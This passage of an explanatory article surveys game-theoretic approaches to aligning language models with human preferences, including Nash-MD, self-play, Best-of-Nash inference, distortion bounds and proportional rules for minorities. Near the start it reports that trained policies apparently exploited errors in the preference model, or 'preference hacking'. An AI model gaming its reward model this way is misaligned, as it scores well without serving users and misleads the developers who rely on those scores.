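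The policies also seem to have exploited errors in the preference model. Self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time when judged by that model with the KL penalty included, but 48.9% of the time when judged by PaLM 2. Part of this gap comes from the penalty, but a policy trained to satisfy one preference model will also tend to score better with that model than with other judges. The policy trained only against the starting model did worst of all, and Munos and colleagues suspect it of "preference hacking", or learning tricks that work on the preference model against that one opponent.

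Their results for all 14 models do contain a majority cycle. RLHF beat self-play with 51.1%, self-play beat another variant with 51.2%, and that variant beat RLHF with 51.0%, all within the margin of error. The best Nash-MD model beat each of the other 13, so a maximal lottery over these models would choose it with certainty.

### Self-play

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduced SPO, the self-play method used in the colour experiments. SPO applies multiplicative weights directly to the policy, so responses that beat the current policy become more likely.

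The model writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model or a person compares them, and each response's share of wins becomes its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers need at least two responses every time they use a prompt and comparisons of new responses throughout training, but they don't need a reward model or a second policy as an opponent.

This version has no KL penalty, so its target is the maximal lottery itself. The error generally falls in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. It falls faster, in proportion to 1/T up to logarithmic factors, if one option beats all the others by at least Δ and no other margin is larger than Δ.

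Both guarantees apply to the average of all the policies, not to the last one. To use the average of 1,000 versions of a language model, a developer would have to store all of them and pick one at random for each answer. The practical algorithm instead returns the single version that does best on validation data, and neither guarantee applies to that version.

The experiments didn't involve language models. In one, three groups with different rankings of three options made up varying shares of the population. SPO came very close to the exact maximal lottery each time, including when unequal groups produced unequal margins, which the colour experiments didn't test. A method with a reward model ended up choosing a single option.

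In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a flat surface, and the preferences between directions formed a cycle. By symmetry, the solution is to walk in every direction equally often. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles. The average over training was therefore close to the solution, although at any one time the robot seems to have tended to walk in a particular direction.

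When the researchers flipped some of the preference labels at random, SPO did as well as the reward-model method on some control tasks and clearly worse on others. A reward model learns from many comparisons at once, so it can average out some of the noise. Annotators who disagree or make mistakes produce this noise even without a cycle.

### Making the last policy usable

Much of the later work tries to make the last policy converge, as it does in Nash-MD. One option is to keep the pull towards the reference policy but measure win rates against the current policy instead of the mixture. Munos and colleagues note that the last policy then converges too, but at a speed that depends on the smallest positive probability in the reference policy, which is extremely small for a language model. Nash-MD's guarantee doesn't depend on that probability. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*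 (2026) lists Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, published in 2025, as a mirror-descent method with a KL penalty whose last policy converges.

Another successor on that list, Extragradient Preference Optimization, belongs to a family of methods that take a trial step, find the win rates there, then go back and use those win rates for the real step. In the colour cycle, if a policy gives red too often, the trial step shifts it towards blue. Green does better against this trial policy, so the real step gives green more weight than it would have without the trial, which counteracts the drift away from the solution.

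The last policy can also converge without a penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that if some equilibrium gives every response some probability, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round once training is under way. Earlier work had shown this only for games with a single equilibrium, and with much worse constants. The requirement that every response have some probability might hold for a short list of good answers, but not for all possible responses. A maximal lottery gives no probability to a response that everyone likes less than another, and most texts a language model could produce are responses like that.

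A weak penalty creates another problem when the developers don't know people's preferences in advance. A model learns only about the answers it tries, and with a weak penalty it can quickly stop trying most of them. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that the losses of standard iterative NLHF during training can grow exponentially with 1/τ. A factor of e^(1/τ), for example, is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and about 10^43 for τ = 0.01. Their method, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization, removes the exponential dependence by using a second policy to search for informative answers and adding a term similar to supervised fine-tuning. The method doesn't need to fit a separate preference model.

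### Choosing among sampled answers

Developers can also leave the language model as it is and apply the voting rule each time a user asks a question. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, call their version of this Best-of-Nash:

1. The model writes N answers to the prompt.
2. A preference model compares every pair.
3. A linear program finds a maximal lottery over the N answers.
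4. The system draws the final answer from this lottery.

There is no KL penalty here, so the system uses an exact maximal lottery over the sampled answers, to the extent that the preference model is right. In the colour cycle, a model that starts with 60% red will almost certainly produce all three colours in 64 tries, and each colour then has a 1/3 chance of being the final answer. With only two tries, the final answer would be the majority winner of the two, and the probabilities would be 60% red, 12% green and 28% blue.

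The method works with models whose parameters the developer can't change. But it requires 2,016 comparisons per question for 64 answers, and it can't find a good answer that the model never writes.

Hosseini and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the preference model's error, ε, and on C, which is 1 divided by the probability of the language model's rarest possible answer. If N is at least 4 · ln(2/ε) · C, no rival beats the result by an average margin of more than 3·ε·C. If the rarest answer has a probability of 1%, C is 100. With predicted shares that are typically off by only 0.1 percentage points, the guarantee then requires about 3,000 answers and still allows the result to lose by an average margin of 0.3. For ordinary text, C is so large that the guarantee is useless. They also prove that no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case, so evidence for the method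 has to come from experiments.

A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with a series of updates. It keeps a base lottery and a current lottery. In each round, it finds every answer's win rate against the current lottery and increases the base probabilities of the answers that do well. It then applies the same increase again to get the next current lottery, as if the opponent were about to repeat its last move. The result is the average of the current lotteries, which is easy to compute because it involves only N numbers, not N language models.

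Hosseini and colleagues tested both algorithms on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a preference model of the same size compared them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged the chosen answer against a reference answer from the dataset, in both orders. Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on TL;DR, from 44.1% to 68.8% on the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer2, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on the instruction dataset UltraFeedback. Nash Mirror Descent came within about two percentage points of these results.

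They also compared the two algorithms with Nash-MD training, using Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, on HelpSteer2.

| Method | Win rate against the reference answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34.2% |
| Training with Nash-MD | 41.5% |
| Best-of-Nash, 64 answers | 50.5% |
| Nash Mirror Descent, 64 answers | 52.0% |

The trained model has to generate only one answer per question, so it takes far less compute to use. It went through the training data only once, with one choice of settings, and a longer or better-tuned run might narrow the gap.

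### Do the gains come from handling cycles?

The best evidence comes from a control experiment in which Hosseini and colleagues applied the Borda rule to the same 64 answers, using the same preference model.

| Dataset | Single answer from the model | Borda rule | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

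The Borda rule achieves 88% to 96% of the improvement. With 100 prompts per dataset, the remaining differences of one to three points could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from having many answers and a good way to compare them, not from the maximal lottery.

In 73.8% of samples, the Borda winner also beats every other answer in a pairwise comparison, so the Borda rule and the maximal lottery both choose it with certainty. Hosseini and colleagues argue that the similar results reflect these particular data and don't make the lottery redundant, because the Borda rule has no guarantee in the other samples. That is correct, but those samples don't all contain a cycle among the best answers, and some may have a Condorcet winner that the Borda rule misses. The comparisons also come from a preference model, so they don't show how often majority preferences among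 people form cycles.

In a separate test on HelpSteer2, they trained a reward model and a preference model from the same starting point on the same comparisons. Choosing the best of 128 answers with the reward model gave a win rate of 64%, and Best-of-Nash with the preference model gave 68%. Cycles could explain this difference, but the preference model also takes both answers as input at once, which may make its comparisons more accurate. Running the Borda rule on the preference model's comparisons would help separate these explanations, but they don't report this for the test.

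Fresh data can also improve results. In *A Minimaximalist Approach*, the reward-model baseline kept learning from comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour, and it performed consistently worse when the researchers froze the reward model partway through training. An NLHF method with fresh comparisons would therefore have an advantage over ordinary RLHF with an old reward model, even if preferences had no cycles. Fresh data can't explain the 59.8% in the summary experiment, since both methods there generated new responses during training and neither collected new human judgements. The more accurate preference model and the choice of settings are more plausible explanations.

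Frequent updates also make the two approaches more alike, because when the data always come from the current policy, a response's Borda score is the win rate that SPO uses as its reward. *A Minimaximalist Approach* therefore suggests that ordinary RLHF, repeated with fresh comparisons and frequent reward model updates, may approach a maximal lottery on average. A developer might then get much of the benefit without adopting a new method, although the latest policy could still keep cycling.

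### Do the trained policies mix their answers?

Language models normally vary their wording, so different answers to the same prompt don't show that a model has learned a maximal lottery. It has learned one only if the probabilities of answers that differ in substance match the majorities. The experiments on summaries and instructions don't test this, because the only reported results are win rates averaged over many prompts. The colour experiments by Maura-Rivero and colleagues show a language model dividing its answers evenly when majority preferences form a cycle, but the training also rewarded variety.

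Averaging the parameters of successive versions of a model does not reliably produce a mixture of them. If one version always answers red and another always answers blue, a network with their average parameters need not give each colour half the time. Munos and colleagues tested two models averaged this way, which won 47.7% and 51.0% of comparisons against RLHF, well below the best Nash-MD model. They suggest that averaging the parameters may be a poor substitute for averaging the policies.

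A KL penalty also keeps some variety, but in proportions that come partly from the reference policy. A proper test would use prompts where majority preferences form a cycle with unequal margins. Researchers would sample hundreds of answers to each prompt, group them by substance, and compare the shares with the exact maximal lottery. They could start with short lists of permitted answers, where they can compute the lottery, then move to open-ended questions. The language models in the experiments here have at most 8 billion parameters, so repeating the test with larger ones would also be useful.

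A model that has learned the right lottery can still answer with the wrong probabilities in use, because developers often generate text at a low temperature, a setting that makes likely choices even more likely. Suppose a model has learned to give the one-word answers a, b and c with the correct probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% from the example with 100 voters. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 66%, 11% and 24%, and always answering c would beat the model by an average margin of 0.08. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers a, which loses to c.

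## How much welfare does the rule secure?

A maximal lottery depends on how many people prefer one alternative to another, but not on how strongly. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, 51 of 100 users value answer x at 0.1 and answer y at 0, while the other 49 value x at 0 and y at 1.

The average utility is 0.051 for x and 0.49 for y. The maximal lottery always picks x, so the highest possible average is 9.6 times the one it achieves. A rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take, and a distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the highest possible average.

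If x were worth only 0.01 to the 51 users, the ratio would be 96. The ratio has no upper limit, so the distortion of maximal lotteries is infinite without further assumptions. Random dictatorship would do better in this example, with a ratio of about 1.8, because it picks y 49% of the time. But the votes would be the same if the 49 were the users who barely cared, and then the majority's choice would be the right one.

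A common assumption is that each voter's utilities add up to 1, so that nobody counts for more by using bigger numbers. Under this assumption, the best possible distortion with m alternatives grows in proportion to m² for rules without lotteries and √m for rules with them, as Shah (2026) summarises in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*. Rules that elect Condorcet winners still have infinite distortion, because an alternative that every voter ranks second can be the Condorcet winner even if it is worth nothing to anyone. A language model has a vast number of possible responses, so even √m is too large to be a useful guarantee.

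### When choices reveal strength of preference

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain a much better bound by assuming that people choose partly at random, and more randomly when they care less. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y in a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β·(u(x) − u(y))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but each user has their own utilities, whereas a reward model fits one set of scores to everybody. The number β describes how strongly users' choices depend on utility. (It is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF.) With β = 0, every choice is a coin toss. With a very large β, users always choose the response they prefer, however slight the preference. With β = 4.6, they choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, but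 choose one worth 0.1 over one worth 0 in only 61%.

These mistakes make the votes more informative. In the example with 100 users and β = 4.6, x gets 61% of the choices made by the 51 and 1% of those made by the 49, or about 32% overall. So y wins by 68 to 32, and the maximal lottery picks y, the better answer. With β = 100, the 51 hardly ever make a mistake, and x wins by 51 to 49 as before.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of maximal lotteries in this model is

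(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

They also write this as (1/2 + o(1))·β, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as β grows. The number of alternatives doesn't appear in the formula.

| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | β | Distortion | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 73% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 43% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 29% |

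### Why the bound holds and no rule can beat it

Take one user and two responses, worth u and v to that user. The expected margin of the first over the second is the chance that the user chooses the first minus the chance that they choose the second. It is never more than

(β/2)·u − s·v, where s = (1 − e^(−β)) / (1 + e^(−β))

Here s is the margin of a response worth 1 over a response worth 0, which is 0.98 when β = 4.6. The inequality follows from how the margin varies with the difference in utility. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is β/2, and flattens as the difference approaches 1. Between 0 and 1 it therefore lies below its tangent at zero and above the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, s).

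- If the first response is better, the tangent limits the margin to (β/2)·(u − v). Since s is at most β/2, changing the second term to −s·v can only raise this limit.
- If the first response is worse, the straight line limits the margin to s·u − s·v. Changing the first term to (β/2)·u can only raise this limit too.

Now let p be a maximal lottery and x\* the alternative with the highest average utility, and write W for average utility. Averaging the inequality over all users and over the draw from p gives

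0 ≤ margin of p over x\* ≤ (β/2)·W(p) − s·W(x\*)

The margin is at least zero because nothing beats a maximal lottery. Rearranging gives W(x\*)/W(p) ≤ β/(2s), which is the bound.

To show that no rule can do better, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose votes contain no useful information. Suppose that β = 4.6 and that 2.3% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few users who love a almost always choose it. The rest prefer the other responses so weakly that they choose against a only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every pairwise vote is a tie.

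The average utility of a is about 0.023, and that of every other response is about 0.0098, so a is 2.34 times as good. But no rule can identify a from the comparisons, because they all appear to be split 50–50. With many responses, a guess will almost always be wrong.

This argument assumes that each user makes only one comparison. If users made more, a rule could look for those who choose a every time. If the same person compared the same responses often enough, the rule could estimate that person's utilities and reach a distortion of 1. Maximal lotteries can't benefit from the extra comparisons in this way, because they use only the totals for each pair. The lower bound still applies to them and to every other rule that gives an alternative a probability of at most 1/m when that alternative loses to all the others.

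*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many comparisons per user are enough to rank language models by average utility. Existing data are far from ideal for this. The paper cites a January 2024 dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### What the guarantee is worth

Gölz and colleagues suggest β = 4.6 as a realistic value, assuming users choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. The resulting guarantee of 43% of the best average utility is useful mainly because the alternative may be no guarantee at all. Real populations are unlikely to be as difficult for the rule as the one in the lower-bound example.

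Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a stronger result for people who largely agree. Suppose average utility would be 0.8 if everyone got their own favourite response, and 0.75 under the best single lottery for everyone. With β = 4.6, a maximal lottery then falls short of the best lottery by at most 1.34 times the difference of 0.05, so its average utility is at least 0.68, or 91% of the best lottery's.

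They also measured the loss using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained a policy with NLHF, which aims at a maximal lottery, and used held-out ratings to calculate the policy's distortion within several groups. The group that did worst had an average distortion of 1.28. This is well below the worst case for β = 4.6, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a chatbot's responses.

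The assumption about mistakes matters more than the exact value of β. If the users who love y also answer more hastily than everyone else, their votes will look like weak preferences. If annotators always choose correctly, even between two nearly equal answers, β is infinite and the original problem returns.

The ratio also depends on what counts as zero. Adding 1 to every utility in the opening example would reduce the ratio from 9.6 to 1.4 without changing anyone's preferences. In the model, zero is the lowest utility any response can have.

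### How ordinary RLHF compares

Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, RLHF follows the Borda rule. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at least about β when β is large, roughly twice that of maximal lotteries. They also prove that it never exceeds the square of the maximal-lottery bound, so it is at most 5.5 when β = 4.6.

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. The proof uses three responses, and the problem already appears at β = 4.6.

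| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that c is in almost every comparison. b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c only 4.4% of the time, so the reward model scores b above a. If the reference policy almost never answers c, the KL limit keeps the trained policy from answering c often, so it chooses b, which has an average utility of 0.04, over a, which has 0.19. In a direct comparison, 69% of the choices would favour a, so NLHF would choose a.

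RLHF's worst-case loss grows at least exponentially with β, as e^Ω(β). In a similar example with β = 10, a is 500 times as good as b, and RLHF still chooses b. The loss has no upper limit if developers choose the two responses in each comparison together instead of drawing them independently, so that some pairs are compared much more often than others. NLHF keeps its guarantee in both situations, as long as every pair appears in the data often enough to estimate its margin.

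These results depend on a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and the ones the reference policy produces. Developers often collect comparisons of the reference policy's own responses, and how bad RLHF can be in that case is an open question. The known lower bound is the one without a KL limit.

The guarantee for NLHF with a KL limit compares its policy with the best policy within that limit. The proof is the same as before, because the opponent in the game can choose any policy within the limit, including the best one. If developers use a KL penalty instead, the guarantee compares the trained policy with every policy that is no further from the reference policy than it is. When β = 4.6, the trained policy achieves at least 43% of the best average utility among these policies.

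This guarantee is weak evidence that the answers are good. If the penalty is so strong that training changes nothing, the only policy to compare with is the reference policy itself, so the guarantee holds trivially. If good answers are very unlikely under the reference policy, the benchmark may leave them out too.

### Voters and alternatives in a space

The spatial model of voting also gives a finite distortion. It measures how badly off a voter is by their distance from the chosen alternative. Distortion is then the average distance under the rule divided by the lowest possible average distance. Voters make no mistakes in this model.

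Suppose a and b are 1 unit apart, and one voter prefers a while the other prefers b. The first voter might be at a and the second halfway between the two. The voters' average distance is then 0.25 from a and 0.75 from b. If the first voter is halfway and the second is at b, these distances are reversed. Whichever alternative a rule picks, it could be three times as far from the voters on average as the other. An even draw gives an expected average distance of 0.5 in both cases, only twice the minimum.

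Charikar and colleagues, in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023), prove that maximal lotteries have a distortion of 3. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) points out that no rule that uses only pairwise totals can do better. Random dictatorship, which uses only first choices, does about as well in the worst case. With n voters its distortion is 3 − 2/n, according to *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026).

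The welfare loss from any single draw of a maximal lottery is also bounded. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) shows that every alternative the lottery might draw has a total distance from the voters less than 8.124 times the smallest total for any alternative.

Maximal lotteries come close to 3 times the minimum total distance only when nearly half the voters are clustered around the best alternative. Suppose 49 of 100 voters are at a, and the other 51 are halfway between a and b but very slightly closer to b. The maximal lottery picks b, and the voters' total distance from b is 2.9 times their total distance from a. Random dictatorship averages only about twice the minimum here, because it often picks a. Using each rule half the time would average about 2.5 times the minimum.

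This suggests combining maximal lotteries with a rule that does well in such cases. Charikar and colleagues used such a mixture to get below 3 for the first time. One rule in the mixture picks a random voter's favourite from a shortlist based on pairwise votes. In 2026, Frank and Ye independently reached 2.5 with an equal mixture of maximal lotteries and a rule called Integrated Veto. Under that rule, each alternative starts with a score equal to its first-choice votes, and voters gradually take points away from their least favourite alternative that still has any. An alternative's probability is proportional to its average score during this process.

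| Rule | Distortion at most |
|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 3 |
| First mixture with maximal lotteries | 2.753 |
| Equal mixture with Integrated Veto | 2.5 |
| Stable 2-lottery | 2.333 |
| Shah's random-size stable lottery | 2.1441 |
| Best rule so far | 2.1248 |

The last three rules change the margin game instead of mixing its solution with another rule. In the game for a stable k-lottery, one player draws k alternatives from a lottery and the other names a challenger. A random voter then picks a favourite from all of them. The first player's best lottery gives any challenger at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of winning. When k = 1, this lottery is the maximal lottery. Shah's rule also randomises the number of draws.

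*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) generalises the game further and reaches a distortion of 2.1248. No rule can go below 2.1126, so little room for improvement remains. The proofs behind the last two rows are recent, and language models contributed many of the ideas. Shah produced his proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol and checked them himself. Cai and colleagues verified part of theirs by computer.

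A stable 2-lottery could be practical for training language models, because it requires only the share of people who prefer each response in every set of three. Annotators would pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two. It isn't clear, though, that distances describe opinions about a chatbot's answers. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one person likes both x and y, and a second also likes x, the distance model implies that the second must like y. But two users can easily agree about one answer and disagree completely about another.

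### The fourth option

Maximal lotteries can choose an outcome that gives every voter less expected utility than another lottery would. Suppose three equal groups of voters each have their own candidate for leader, worth 1 to that group and 0 to the others. Having no leader is worth 0.3 to everyone. Two of the three groups prefer no leader to any given candidate, so the maximal lottery selects no leader with certainty, and every voter gets 0.3. Picking one of the three candidates at random, with equal chances, would give every voter an expected utility of 1/3.

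| Option | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No leader | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For each candidate, two-thirds of the voters would rather have no leader. Having no leader is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. Yet an even draw among a, b and c would give every voter an expected utility of 1/3.

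This is compatible with the ordinal efficiency of maximal lotteries, which rules out only improvements that hold for every set of utilities that fits the rankings. If having no leader were worth 0.9, the rankings would be the same, but everyone would prefer that to a one-in-three chance of getting their favourite. A rule that uses only rankings must give the same result in both cases.

The random mistakes that Gölz and colleagues assume would prevent the worst versions of this. If having no leader were worth only 0.03 and β were 4.6, each candidate would win 64% of the choices against it, and the maximal lottery would never choose it. If it were worth 0.3, it would still win 55% of the choices against each candidate. The even draw's average utility is about 1.11 times that of having no leader in this case, well within the bound of 2.34.

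The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a remedy in 2022 called a maximal lottery-lottery. It treats every lottery over the candidates as a candidate itself. Voters report their utilities, and the rule chooses a probability distribution over lotteries. To compare two distributions, one draws a lottery from each and checks which lottery gives a random voter the higher expected utility. A maximal lottery-lottery is a distribution that no other beats on average in this comparison.

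In the example, everyone would vote for the even draw over having no leader. But a lottery that gives a and b a probability of 1/2 each and c none beats the even draw by two groups to one, so the rule has to randomise among lotteries as well. Over both draws, a, b and c can each have a probability of 1/3, and the rule never chooses the fourth option.

Nobody has proved that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists. Garrabrant (2022), in *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, shows that one exists if the rule can use only a finite list of lotteries, by the same argument that proves maximal lotteries exist. The full set of lotteries is infinite, and a tiny change in a lottery's probabilities can switch a voter's support from one lottery to another. The standard existence theorems for infinite games don't cover games with such jumps.

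Garrabrant also ran a small numerical test with three voters and three candidates, restricting the probabilities to a grid of multiples of a small fraction. Two versions of the grid gave almost the same overall probabilities, about 26%, 42% and 32%. This is weak evidence that the results converge as the grid becomes finer. The finite version would be enough for practical use.

One reader attempted a general proof but withdrew it after finding counterexamples to the method. *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, by the pseudonymous writer lorxus, later proved existence under a different definition, which compares lotteries by the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities. Garrabrant replied that this amounts to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide gains between people who must reach an agreement. He likes that solution, but it doesn't settle his conjecture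 and can reject a candidate whom a majority rank first.

Even if the conjecture is true, a maximal lottery-lottery requires more information than pairwise comparisons usually provide. It also does not satisfy Condorcet's principle in its usual form, because an alternative is certain to win only if it beats every lottery over the alternatives, not just every other alternative.

One reply to the objection is that people who are risk-averse and fear being ruled by someone else's candidate may prefer having no leader to a draw they would lose two times out of three. For them, having no leader has a utility above 1/3, so the maximal lottery gives the right result. The example assumes otherwise, since a utility of 0.3 for having no leader means that each voter would rather take the draw. So the reply doesn't refute the example, but it casts doubt on how often similar cases occur.

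The same question arises with a chatbot that can answer a political question in favour of one of three camps or give a neutral answer that nobody likes much. If users mainly want to avoid an answer that attacks their views, the neutral answer is better. If they would accept that risk for a one-in-three chance of an answer they really like, a random draw among the three partisan answers is better. Comparisons between single answers don't show which option users prefer, but developers could ask them to choose between the neutral answer and the draw.

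## What happens to minorities and subgroups?

When 51 of 100 users prefer response x to response y, a maximal lottery always picks x, while random dictatorship picks x with probability 0.51 and y with probability 0.49. Both rules treat all users equally, but under a maximal lottery the 49 who prefer y never get it.

### Majority rule or proportional shares

One argument for always picking x is that it satisfies more people. At 51–49 the difference is negligible, because a proportional draw gives a random user the answer they prefer 0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02% of the time, compared with 51% if the model always picks x. At 90–10 the figures are 82% and 90%. Majority rule also makes more sense when one answer is correct. If 30% of annotators prefer an answer that repeats a medical myth, a proportional model repeats the myth to 30% of users.

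Proportional shares are easiest to defend when the same people lose every time. If the minority changes from question to question, most users get their way at least about half the time under majority rule. But if the same 49% are outvoted on every political question, the model never gives them an answer they prefer on those questions. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* adds that majority rule is unstable near a tie. When x's support rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, its probability jumps from 0 to 1, while a proportional rule would raise it by 0.2 percentage points. Random dictatorship, which is a proportional rule, is also strategyproof. Which rule gives users more utility on average depends on how strongly each side feels.

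A KL penalty reduces the majority's advantage. If the reference policy gives x and y equal probability, the penalty that Munos and colleagues used in their main experiment (τ = 0.008) gives x a probability of about 78% when the vote is 51–49. With τ = 0.25, x's probability is close to its share of the vote when the majority is narrow, and a 60–40 vote gives x 59.9%. But if the reference policy rarely answers y, a penalty that strong keeps y rare however people vote.

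### A mixture need not be proportional

Even when a maximal lottery spreads probability over several answers, the probabilities need not match the share of people who rank each answer first. In the earlier example with 100 voters, 40 ranked a first, 35 ranked b first and 25 ranked c first, but the lottery gave a 50%, b 20% and c 30%.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* gives an example with a larger gap. Three groups of annotators favour responses x, y and z respectively. Each of the first two groups is evenly split on how to rank the other two responses, while everyone in the third group prefers y to x.

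| Response | Annotators who rank it first | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| x | 42% | 25% |
| y | 25% | 25% |
| z | 33% | 50% |

If the shares are 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% instead, z gets 94%. The third group could also produce this result by lying. If its members were really divided evenly between x and y, x would be the Condorcet winner and z would get 0%. By all claiming to prefer y to x, this third of the annotators would raise z, their favourite, to 94%.

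### Can a different game match people's preferences?

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, studied whether changing the payoffs of the margin game could make a model's answers proportional. Their target was the preference-matching policy. Xiao and colleagues had proposed this policy because they thought it unwise to ignore the minority when 51% prefer one response. If people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, the policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its score.

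With two responses, the target probabilities match the vote shares exactly. With three, target probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% correspond to a population in which the first response beats the second in 62.5% of comparisons and the third in 71%. For that population, a maximal lottery would always pick the first response.

Shi and colleagues let the payoff be any function of the share of people who prefer one response to the other. The game elects Condorcet winners whenever the payoff for losing a comparison is lower than for a tie and the payoff for winning is at least as high as for a tie. Matching preferences is much harder, and Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff function makes the target policy the only solution in every case.

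Their theorem assumes that the payoff for two different responses depends only on the ratio of their target probabilities, and that the payoff for two identical responses is a constant. Neither may depend on the number of responses, n. A game that breaks this last condition shows why it matters:

- If the players choose different responses, the first player loses the target probability of the opponent's response divided by that of their own.
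- If they choose the same response, the first player gains n − 1.

Suppose the first player follows the target policy π and the opponent always chooses y. Each of the n − 1 other responses x lowers the first player's expected payoff by π(x) · π(y)/π(x) = π(y). Matching y raises it by π(y) · (n − 1), so the total is zero whichever y the opponent chooses. The target policy is therefore a solution, but the reward for a match has to be n − 1, and for a language model n is enormous and unknown.

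The theorem doesn't rule out other training methods. It covers games without a KL penalty, and Shi and colleagues note that Xiao and colleagues had already achieved preference matching with a slightly modified form of RLHF. Even ordinary RLHF would reach the target if the reference policy gave every response equal probability and the KL penalty had a weight of 1, because the trained probabilities would then be proportional to e^r. A more basic problem is that nobody yet knows what the preference-matching policy should be when people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, as in a majority cycle.

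### What pairwise votes reveal about minorities

Random dictatorship avoids that difficulty because it uses only first choices, but pairwise comparisons don't show how many people put each response first. Suppose half the annotators rank a, b, c and the other half rank c, b, a. Every pairwise vote is a tie, and nobody puts b first. If half instead rank b, a, c and half rank c, a, b, every vote is again a tie, so a method that uses only the vote totals can't distinguish this population from the first, even though half the annotators now put b first.

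*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* calls a rule population-proportional if, for some fixed α > 0, it gives every response a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank that response first. Random dictatorship achieves α = 1. Maximal lotteries and the Borda rule don't satisfy the condition for any α, because they can give zero probability to a large group's favourite.

If there are M responses and every pair is tied, the pairwise totals are consistent with any two responses each being the favourite of half the population. Any method must give some response a probability of 1/M or less. If half the population ranks that response first, its proportional share is 1/2, so it gets at most 2/M of its share. Therefore, no method based only on pairwise totals can guarantee an α above 2/M (2% with 100 responses) for every population.

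Most populations are easier than this. The paper's own rule chooses each response with probability proportional to its vote share in its worst pairwise contest. People who rank a response first vote for it in every contest, so its lowest vote is at least as large as the number of people who rank it first. In the example with 100 voters, the lowest votes for a, b and c are 40, 35 and 25, which happen to equal their first-choice votes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's election with 21 voters, the lowest votes match the first-choice votes less closely.

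| Candidate | Voters who rank it first | Lowest pairwise vote | Proportional rule | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 8 of 21 | 28% | 0% |
| B | 33% | 10 of 21 | 34% | 0% |
| C | 29% | 11 of 21 | 38% | 100% |
| D | 0% | 0 of 21 | 0% | 0% |

The proportional rule also limits what a group can gain by lying. A group that makes up a third of the population can't raise its favourite above 67%, whereas the group described above reached 94% under a maximal lottery.

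But the rule does not satisfy cloning-consistency. Suppose supporters of b in the 100-voter example replace b with two versions of it, and 60 voters prefer the first. Each version's lowest vote is still 35, so together they get 70/135, or 52%, up from 35%. This is a serious weakness when the rule is used with language models, which can produce any number of variants of an answer.

No rule can both elect Condorcet winners with certainty and be population-proportional, because choosing one response with certainty leaves no probability for the responses other people prefer. As a compromise, the paper includes a setting that shifts probability towards the responses whose lowest votes are highest. At one extreme the rule is unchanged, and at the other it elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

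In tests on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional rule reached α = 0.49, compared with 0 for RLHF and NLHF, but its choices were less popular. They beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, only ten points better than choosing at random, while RLHF's and NLHF's choices won about 78% and 77%.

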